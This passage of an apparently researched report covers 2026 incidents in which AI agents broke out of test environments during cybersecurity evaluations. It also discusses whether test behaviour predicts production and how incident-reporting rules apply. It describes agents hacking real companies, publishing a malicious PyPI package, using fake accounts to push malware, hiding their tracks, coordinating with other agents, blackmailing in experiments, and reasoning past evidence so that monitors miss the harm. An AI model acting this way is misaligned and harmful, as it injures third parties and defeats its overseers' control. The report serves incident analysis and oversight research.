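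A higher severity rating in June might not have prevented the break-in. In early July, OpenAI closed the security holes it had found, but the agents found another way out and were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI had not yet recognised that the agents would keep looking for gaps. To stop them, it would have needed to investigate their conduct as well as the outage.

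Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not yet know which language model was involved, according to Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Any estimate OpenAI made that day of the harm its agents had done would have left out this attack.

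OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and is writing rules that tie severity partly to behaviour. Staff will have to escalate when agents try to get around a boundary, coordinate without permission or circumvent another organisation's security, even if nothing has broken. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so a rule like this would probably have stopped the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as most severe. The rule will also interrupt some harmless tests, which is a reason to reserve it for the most severe alerts.

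### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude broke into the live systems of three organisations in six of these runs.

Irregular, a company that builds evaluations, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

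Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and other information, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Each time, the model recognised that the company was real and continued anyway. In July Anthropic considered this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The model took credentials from that system and used them to access one of the company's databases.

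An internal research model broke into a company's web application after it failed to reach its fictional target. Later in the run, it concluded that the application was real and stopped.

In the fourth and earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic missed this run in its July search, and staff found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

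Anthropic notified the first three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. By September it had notified everyone affected. If Anthropic had waited for a victim to complain, it might never have rated these events.

Outsiders can find more evidence of an incident when it involves a public system. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, that a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents correctly identified the package Mythos 5 had uploaded, which Anthropic had not named. An outsider could not have done the same for a private database.

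### Two accounts of the same events

Anthropic's judgment changed considerably between July and September.

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Main explanation | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | A misconfiguration opened the way, but the models also showed biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Whether the models thought the targets were simulated | Mostly yes, judging by what they wrote | They leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it |
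| Mythos 5 | Its persistence fell "short of ideal behavior" | The most worrying case |
| Internal research model | It stopped once it realised the target was real, which was encouraging | It may have stopped by luck |
| Opus 4.7 | It knew the target was real but assumed the exercise included it | The same, and attacking on that assumption was reckless |

Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. "Recklessness" is a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had partly changed its position by 31 August, when it blamed both its operational security and the models' alignment.

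Anthropic's main concern moved from the Opus 4.7 case, which had the most serious impact, to the Mythos 5 case, which had the worst conduct, though the facts about the harm barely changed. A summary in the September assessment mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July report leaves out, but Anthropic doesn't cite this as a reason for its new view. People could likewise disagree about which incident should rank higher, depending on whether they rate by harm or by conduct.

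In July Anthropic relied mainly on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that it believed this. For the September assessment, researchers returned to particular points in the run, changed the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they didn't meaningfully change what it did until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

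The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The results therefore contained readable evidence that it was real, and the model in the original run probably interpreted that evidence in the way that let it carry on.

The internal research model continued its attack in most reruns, so its earlier decision to stop was weak evidence of good conduct. Opus 4.7, the model in the most damaging case, attacked much less often in reruns where the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. It may therefore have been easier to correct than Mythos 5.

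Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed". The July account still had some basis, since the models had false information about their environment and Mythos 5 stopped when the truth was beyond doubt. Anthropic still holds that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The open connection let the models reach real companies, and the September findings help explain why the models attacked them despite the warning signs.

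An automated reviewer can make the same mistake as Anthropic's staff. The company tested a monitoring system that reads models' reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. If the shop's agent writes "this is only staging" and then deletes the live order table, an engineer should check what the agent had already seen, such as the name of the database or a recent customer order, before treating the deletion as an honest mistake.

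Anthropic published the July account a week after starting its review, and the reassessment nearly six weeks after that. The fast disclosure was useful to other companies, which could check their own tests, but judging the models' motives required more than a week of work. A company in this position can report the harm promptly and leave its rating of the agent's conduct open.

### The UK AI Security Institute

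AISI's incident did much less damage. An agent used fake identities to push malicious code on a public software project. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike in the OpenAI case, the agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach the internet.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances.

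AISI nevertheless treats this as a serious incident, partly because it came close to causing harm. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If a less careful maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached everyone who used the project, and a severity rating based on reach would take that into account.

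The agent's conduct is another reason for a high rating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that when the maintainer challenged the agent, it replied, "I don't think your warning is fair". It then edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

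In September Anthropic had credited its models with neither concealing evidence nor trying to coordinate with other agents in the four incidents. Agents in the AISI tests did both. By Anthropic's criteria, the least harmful incident therefore involved some of the worst conduct. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in these tests to be severe.

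AISI also admits that it had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. A company that decided a few years ago to treat all test incidents as minor could easily make the same mistake.

### Blame and missing safeguards

Several outside commentators put the responsibility on the testers. Willison (2026) writes that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's incidents to the misconfiguration, not to "a model deciding to break out". The misconfiguration explains how the models got online, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real.

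Others regard the agents' behaviour as the main news. One investigator of the OpenAI case, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt meant to show off powerful models. This is hard to believe of the OpenAI incident, since Hugging Face reported the break-in before anyone had connected it to OpenAI.

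The companies reply that released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

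These results are good evidence that the same events are less likely in ordinary use, though the companies obtained them afterward, on cases they already knew about. They don't make the break-ins less severe, because the models were running without those safeguards when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face and the other victims.

The reply also gives a reason to doubt that test environments are safer than production. With the safeguards off, testers depend more on isolation, and Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. If that layer fails, an unreleased model with few restrictions can reach the internet, which is arguably worse than the same failure in a finished product. This argument applies mainly to AI developers and evaluators.

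### What outside investigators have checked

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to review the transcripts, and because Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, they could not rule out that it misled them. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions.

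A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objects to these terms and suggests that the law should require companies to accept independent investigations of incidents above a set level of severity. Investigations would then depend less on a company's goodwill, but companies would have a strong reason to rate their incidents just below the threshold unless someone else did the rating.

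METR does not appear to have published its findings on Anthropic's four incidents by early December 2026, although the initial eight weeks of access that Anthropic announced in September should have ended. It has published other work on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses part of a report that Anthropic wrote in August, using only that report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

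For now, the September reassessment rests mostly on Anthropic's own analysis, but the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the case that worried it most. They have less information about the January incident, for which Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment.

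## Does behaviour in tests predict behaviour in production?

Rating an incident by the agent's conduct assumes that an agent that misbehaves in a test would do something similar in production. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered criticism of their summer incidents partly by pointing out that their released products run under different conditions. If that difference makes bad behaviour in a test a poor guide to production, the same is true of good behaviour.

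Test results can mislead because production differs from the test environment, which may change what the agent does or what its actions lead to. They can also mislead when the agent treats its situation as a test and adjusts its behaviour.

### One changed permission

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to close customer accounts that nobody has used for five years. The agent should mark these accounts "inactive" rather than delete them, because the shop needs the order history for its tax records. Engineers run the job 200 times in staging, each time on a fresh copy of the database. After each run, a script checks that the right accounts are inactive and no records are missing, and all 200 runs pass.

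In 30 of those runs, the agent first tried to delete the accounts. Its staging token let it read and edit customer records but not delete them, so the database rejected the command. The agent then marked the accounts inactive and reported that it had finished. The script checked only the final state of the database, so nobody learned of the attempts.

The production token is the same except that it can also delete customer records. An engineer added that permission in the spring for another job and never removed it. If the agent behaves in production as it did in staging, about 15% of its jobs will delete accounts. The chance that none of the first ten jobs deletes an account is 0.85^10, or about 20%.

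The agent behaved the same way in both environments. The shop's test script checked only outcomes, and in staging a missing permission determined the outcome. If the script had also recorded refused commands, the shop would have had 30 warnings before release, without any harm.

Behaviour in staging can also overstate the damage an agent could do in production. If the staging token grants full access and the production token grants limited access, the agent may delete things in staging that it could not delete in production. Other differences between the environments have similar effects.

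| What differs | Example at the shop | Likely effect on the staging result |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Staging has 500 tidy invented orders, while production has two million, some with missing fields | Understates the danger |
| Tools | The staging payment service always replies "success". The real one sometimes times out, and the agent charges the customer again | Understates it |
| Instructions | Only the production prompt lists what the agent may touch | Overstates it |
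| Safeguards | A monitor blocks large deletions, but only in production | Overstates it |
| Model version | The provider updates the model after the tests | Could do either |

Even if staging matches production when engineers build it, the two will diverge over time, which engineers call environment drift. For example, someone might fix an urgent fault directly in production and forget to copy the fix to staging, or customers might start placing a kind of order that the test records don't include. A clean staging result from January is therefore weaker evidence about production in June, even if nobody has changed the agent.

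OpenAI tested whether the behaviour of ChatGPT models before release predicts their behaviour afterwards (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the newer model would misbehave once released, then compared the forecast with the actual rate.

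Rates of misbehaviour typically varied more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI also adjusted its instructions to the models during these periods, so the variation doesn't come only from users.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. When they had GPT-5.4 redo its own production conversations in the test system, most of the error remained, so most of it came from the test system rather than from a change in what users were asking. With a perfect copy of the production environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a mismatch, since corrected, between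 the software that generated replies in the test system and the software used in production.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or says, that someone is testing it. Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

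The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they asked the question directly. They also assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

Traditional safety tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 spontaneously reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs of such tests, compared with 0.018% of production conversations.

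A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models with public weights. In every model they found a signal that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did contain one. A company that searches its transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" will therefore miss much of a model's awareness that it is being tested.

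It is less clear whether knowing they are in a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Knecht and colleagues' finding that when a reasoning model said it was in a test, this had little effect on its behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues' finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can be good at one and not the other.

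Experiments that alter a model's internal activity point to a larger effect. In a technique called steering, researchers strengthen or weaken the signal associated with being in a test and observe what the model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites steering experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem that changed how readily models complied with harmful requests. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying it was being tested and found that, in some cases, this made it more likely to misbehave in tests designed to tempt it.

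These findings are compatible if a model's statements about a test don't reliably show what it has recognised. Steering also has a weakness, because altering a model's internal activity may change more than its awareness of the test.

### The blackmail experiment of 2025

Anthropic's blackmail experiment, in which models threatened to expose a fictional user's affair, is the best-known evidence that models behave better when they think they are in a test. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the first version in May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

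A month later, Anthropic published results for models from several companies. According to Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was a test, then sorted the runs by the model's conclusion. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports that the model blackmailed "far more" when it stated that the scenario was real. If that holds for other misconduct, a model that recognises its tests will look safer in them than it is in production.

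The comparison is suggestive, but Anthropic grouped the runs by whether the model called the scenario real or a test, instead of telling half of the copies one thing and half the other. A copy that took the threat to its existence seriously might have been more likely both to call the scenario real and to resort to blackmail. Anthropic also acknowledged that its prompts placed many important facts unnaturally close together, which may have made the affair look like something the model was supposed to use.

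Later results are hard to compare with these because a lower blackmail rate could mean that a model has become less likely to blackmail people in real situations or better at recognising a well-known test. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported much less misconduct from newer models in the original blackmail tests. But in October 2025 the company declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three such scenarios, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model's output had often included statements that it was in a test, and in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) the company wrote that it did not trust the results "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations".

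### The capture-the-flag replication of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic reported a result that supports the opposite conclusion. After its models had broken into real companies' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, Anthropic simulated the situation. The models could find the flag only by going outside the permitted scope, and the internet they could reach was fake. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

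Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Five other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%.

Anthropic then read the harmful runs and found that in every one the model had treated something as fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it seemed to think the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people or organisations were bots or actors. The newer models did less harm partly because they decided less often that they were in a simulation, and partly because they were more restrained when they thought they were in one.

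A short formula shows why this matters for production:

P(harm) = P(fake) × P(harm | fake) + P(real) × P(harm | real)

P(fake) is the chance that the model classifies its situation as fake, and P(harm | fake) is the chance that it does harm if it has classified the situation that way. The other two terms are the corresponding chances for a situation it classifies as real.

Suppose a model decides that 60% of its test runs are simulations, does harm in half of those, and never does harm when it thinks the situation is real. It will do harm in 30% of its tests. If it mistakes only one production job in 1,000 for a simulation, and again does harm in half of those, it will do harm in 0.05% of production jobs. The test would then overstate the rate of harm in production by a factor of 600.

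This reassuring calculation depends on the last term being zero, which the replication can't establish. Mythos 5 had only about 27 harmless runs. Even if it believed that everything was real in all of them, its true rate of harm when it believes this could be as high as 10%.

Anthropic gives several other reasons for caution. An automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. The company doesn't know how often real work involves an impossible task or unclear permission. The models were also right that the situation was fake, and a model that correctly identifies a simulation has done less wrong than one that attacks a real company. A language model had written the messages from the supposed humans, which may have revealed the simulation.

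### Rerunning the real incidents

The calculation also requires a model to recognise when it is in production. Mythos 5 failed to do so in the original incident. In its written reasoning, it treated the results of 72% of its actions as part of a simulation and clearly identified about 1% as signs of the real internet. Separate copies of the model that saw the same results without the earlier context judged 79% of them to come from real systems.

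Anthropic's reruns of the incidents give figures for what would have made the models stop.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | What the model did in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | Said the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went outside its permitted area in about 45% either way |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the server was live on the public internet | Never uploaded its malicious package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it |
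| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the task's scope just before its next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | Acted against the target in about 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | Acted against it in about 23%, almost always only by reading |
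| Internal research model | Offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty | Gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target |

The Mythos 5 reruns give reason to doubt that the model will behave once it reaches production. What finally stopped it was a blunt statement that the system was real, and ordinary production systems rarely contain one as explicit.

The reminders suggest that the model tends to continue whatever it has started. An instruction about scope usually worked when it was the last thing the model had read, but often failed after three more turns of the model's own activity. A five-minute staging test may therefore not predict behaviour well in a production job that runs all night. Small changes made a large difference to the other two models, so a company that gives its agents a clear way to give up may prevent some of the misconduct it would otherwise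 have to rate.

Reruns are imperfect evidence too. Each one began partway through a transcript that already contained the model's earlier actions, so some of the misbehaviour may be a continuation of those actions. A Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, and other language models graded the results. Anthropic is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the exact percentages.

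### Why the two results disagree

In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved worse when it said the situation was real, so an obvious test would understate the danger. In the 2026 replication, however, the models did severe harm only when they said something was fake, so the test would overstate the danger.

A likely explanation is that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour differently in the two scenarios. If a model recognises the blackmail story as a test, it can infer that the testers want to know whether it will blackmail someone, and that it passes by not doing so. In a hacking exercise, it can infer that the target is fake and that breaking in hurts nobody. Li and colleagues write that models may behave well because someone is testing them, or badly because they think their actions have no consequences. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same models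 through both scenarios, and the experiments were more than a year apart.

A model's claim that everything is fake may also be an excuse for its behaviour rather than the cause. If Mythos 5 had already settled on the attack and then looked for a reason to continue, it would find one in production too. The reruns somewhat support this reading, because the model's behaviour changed little when its stated view of what was real changed. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and the model did stop when told plainly that the server was real.

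Other results fit neither pattern. In the simulated AI laboratory that Lynch and colleagues built, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it suspected a test and in 4 of the 8 in which it didn't. With so few runs, that is effectively no difference. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicion of tests significantly more often than earlier models. Yet it had the lowest rate of severe harm in the capture-the-flag replication, at 12%. A company that knows a model noticed a test still can't tell from that alone whether the result overstates or understates how often the model would misbehave in production.

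An agent in ordinary staging is probably in a situation more like the hacking exercise than the blackmail story. It can see "staging" in the database's name and correctly conclude that less is at stake. If it deletes a table because it thinks the table is disposable, it might take more care with the live one, so the deletion could make the danger in production look greater than it is.

The shop can check this by rerunning the job in an isolated copy that has production names and realistic invented records. If the agent deletes the table in 20 of 100 runs with the staging label and in 2 of 100 without it, the label was causing most of the deletions. The main risk is then that the agent will mistake production for staging, as the PocketOS agent may have done. If it deletes the table in about 20 runs either way, the shop has no reason to expect better behaviour after release.

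Such carelessness might come from training in simulations. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the website or application was simulated. It was right about this each time, because the training used mock websites. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The company did not establish that this caused the incident, and the model made such excuses less often as training went on.

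### Tests built from real usage

Building tests from real work can reduce both problems. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content and lying about the use of tools. Because the conversations came from real users, the model being tested had few clues that it was in a test. It showed signs of test awareness at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in production.

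The researchers compared forecasts from replayed conversations with forecasts from OpenAI's usual tests of forbidden content, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of such content in production changed by at least half between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. They may still help show what a model will do under pressure, but they were poor predictors of whether customers would see more forbidden content.

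For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was not clearly more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it had been under the previous model. Overall accuracy was about the same, and the replayed conversations gave the closer estimate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They did better where the rate had changed substantially, with the closer estimate in 8 of 11 cases, and those are the changes a company most needs to know about.

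Outsiders can do a weaker version of the test. Estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. This is fairly good for such old conversations, though the method might work less well for models from other companies.

Agents are harder to test this way than chatbots, because their next step depends on files, databases and services that have changed since the original job. Letting an unreleased model use the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave this model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past replies and read-only access to some services. They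 then had GPT-5.4 compare each imitated session with a real one and pick the real one. It chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without those aids, it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time.

Even a realistic test may not accurately predict how often an agent will delete something, especially if such events are rare. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a test of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The replayed ChatGPT conversations also covered only the model's next reply, while an agent's worst decisions may come hours into a job.

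The shop could do the same on a small scale by replaying last month's production jobs in an isolated copy of the environment whenever it changes the model. It would have too few jobs to measure rare failures, but it would be testing the agent on its real work.

### What has carried over so far

The best evidence that behaviour in tests carries over to production concerns common chatbot failings, measured on real conversations. Researchers have checked forecasts of these failings against what happened after release. They have not published a comparable check for destructive actions by agents, which are the subject of most severity disputes.

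Some kinds of misconduct have appeared both in contrived tests and in real use. Lynch and colleagues point to an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The case shows that an agent can try to coerce someone in a situation nobody designed to produce coercion, but a single case doesn't support a rate anywhere near 96%.

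A model's tendency to cross boundaries can also extend from one kind of task to another. Anthropic gave its models simulated programming and data work that they couldn't finish without crossing a boundary of their closed-off environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, so its behaviour wasn't confined to hacking exercises. Opus 5 tried in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in this test, at 70%, but a fairly low rate in the capture-the-flag replication, at 27%, so the models' ranking in one test didn't hold in the other.

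Results can differ even between two very similar tests. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack, Opus 5 always declined to continue. At the equivalent point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined.

Good behaviour in tests is a less reliable predictor. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that it scored about as well on alignment as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. None of those tests revealed misconduct as severe as what followed, because the company had never tried an exercise that had conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. Good behaviour in a test is evidence about the situations tested, and an agent in production will eventually face others.

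This gives a company reason to treat misconduct in a test as a warning, even when it can't say how often the behaviour will recur. Anthropic did roughly that when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after its models' misconduct in cybersecurity evaluations.

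## How laws and official guidance treat incidents outside production

Anthropic's higher risk estimate was a judgment about its own models, while regulators make the narrower decision of which events a company must report to them. US federal guidance counts an agent's misconduct in a test even if it affects nobody outside the company. State laws count it only in a few extreme circumstances. In the European Union, lawyers disagree about whether the law covers such tests.

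### The US agencies' key practices

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA has the broadest definition. It defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls, whether in development, evaluation or use. These controls include the limits on the agent's task and the measures that keep people in charge of it. An agent that oversteps its task in staging can therefore cause a control incident without touching production.

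An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If a stranger hides a command in a web page and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the action as instructed and don't regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. The operator's limits can be implicit or explicit, so the false tip to the Philadelphia police could count even though Anthropic hadn't explicitly prohibited submitting forms.

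A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies recommend that organisations set up severity scores for both incidents and near misses, but list the scores as an area for future work. For now they name two factors: the agent's actions and the degree of impact on internal or external systems. The first factor rates conduct and the second rates harm, and each organisation decides how much weight to give them.

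The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or that violates the law or a security policy. It has no exception for test systems. But if the online shop's agent deletes a staging database with a token the shop gave it, someone could argue that it had authority. The newer definition avoids most of that argument because it depends on whether the agent exceeded its task.

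The agencies say that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or contacts a stranger may cause a control incident without compromising any computer.

In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) discusses the visa applications that Claude filed with the State Department. Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department said nobody had compromised its systems, so this was not a conventional intrusion, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident.

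The practices are voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, which could include the shop. Three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

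More guidance is likely. In November 2026 NIST published IR 8621, a report on a May workshop that more than 400 people attended. The workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the report, lists future work that includes updating SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. NIST also plans to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. That would help the shop, since it can see what its agent did in staging but only the developer can change the model.

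### Federal duties to disclose

The White House has gone further than the agencies, at least in its language. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House AI task force demanded that developers report any incident involving their models without delay and promptly repair the damage, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting, the task force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how companies should alert federal officials.

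The incidents behind this demand came from testing and internal use, so the task force evidently doesn't consider such events exempt. But Hoefer describes a statement and a process still under design, not a statute that defines an incident and penalizes hiding one. A company could easily dispute whether a particular event counted.

A binding federal duty to report cyber incidents is also on hold. In 2022 Congress passed a law, CIRCIA, that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents. The rule that would put it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

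### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

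1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

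A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as an unsupervised cyberattack or evasion of the developer's or user's control.

All of this applies whether or not the model is in production. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's development and storage as well as its use, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. However, the first three kinds of incident require extreme harm. An agent could destroy a company's only copy of its customer records, in any environment, without meeting that threshold.

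The fourth kind of incident involves deception and requires no harm. It is the closest the law comes to rating incidents by conduct, and it is the only part with an exclusion for tests. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If researchers build a scenario to find out whether a model will disable its monitoring, and it does, the developer doesn't have to report it.

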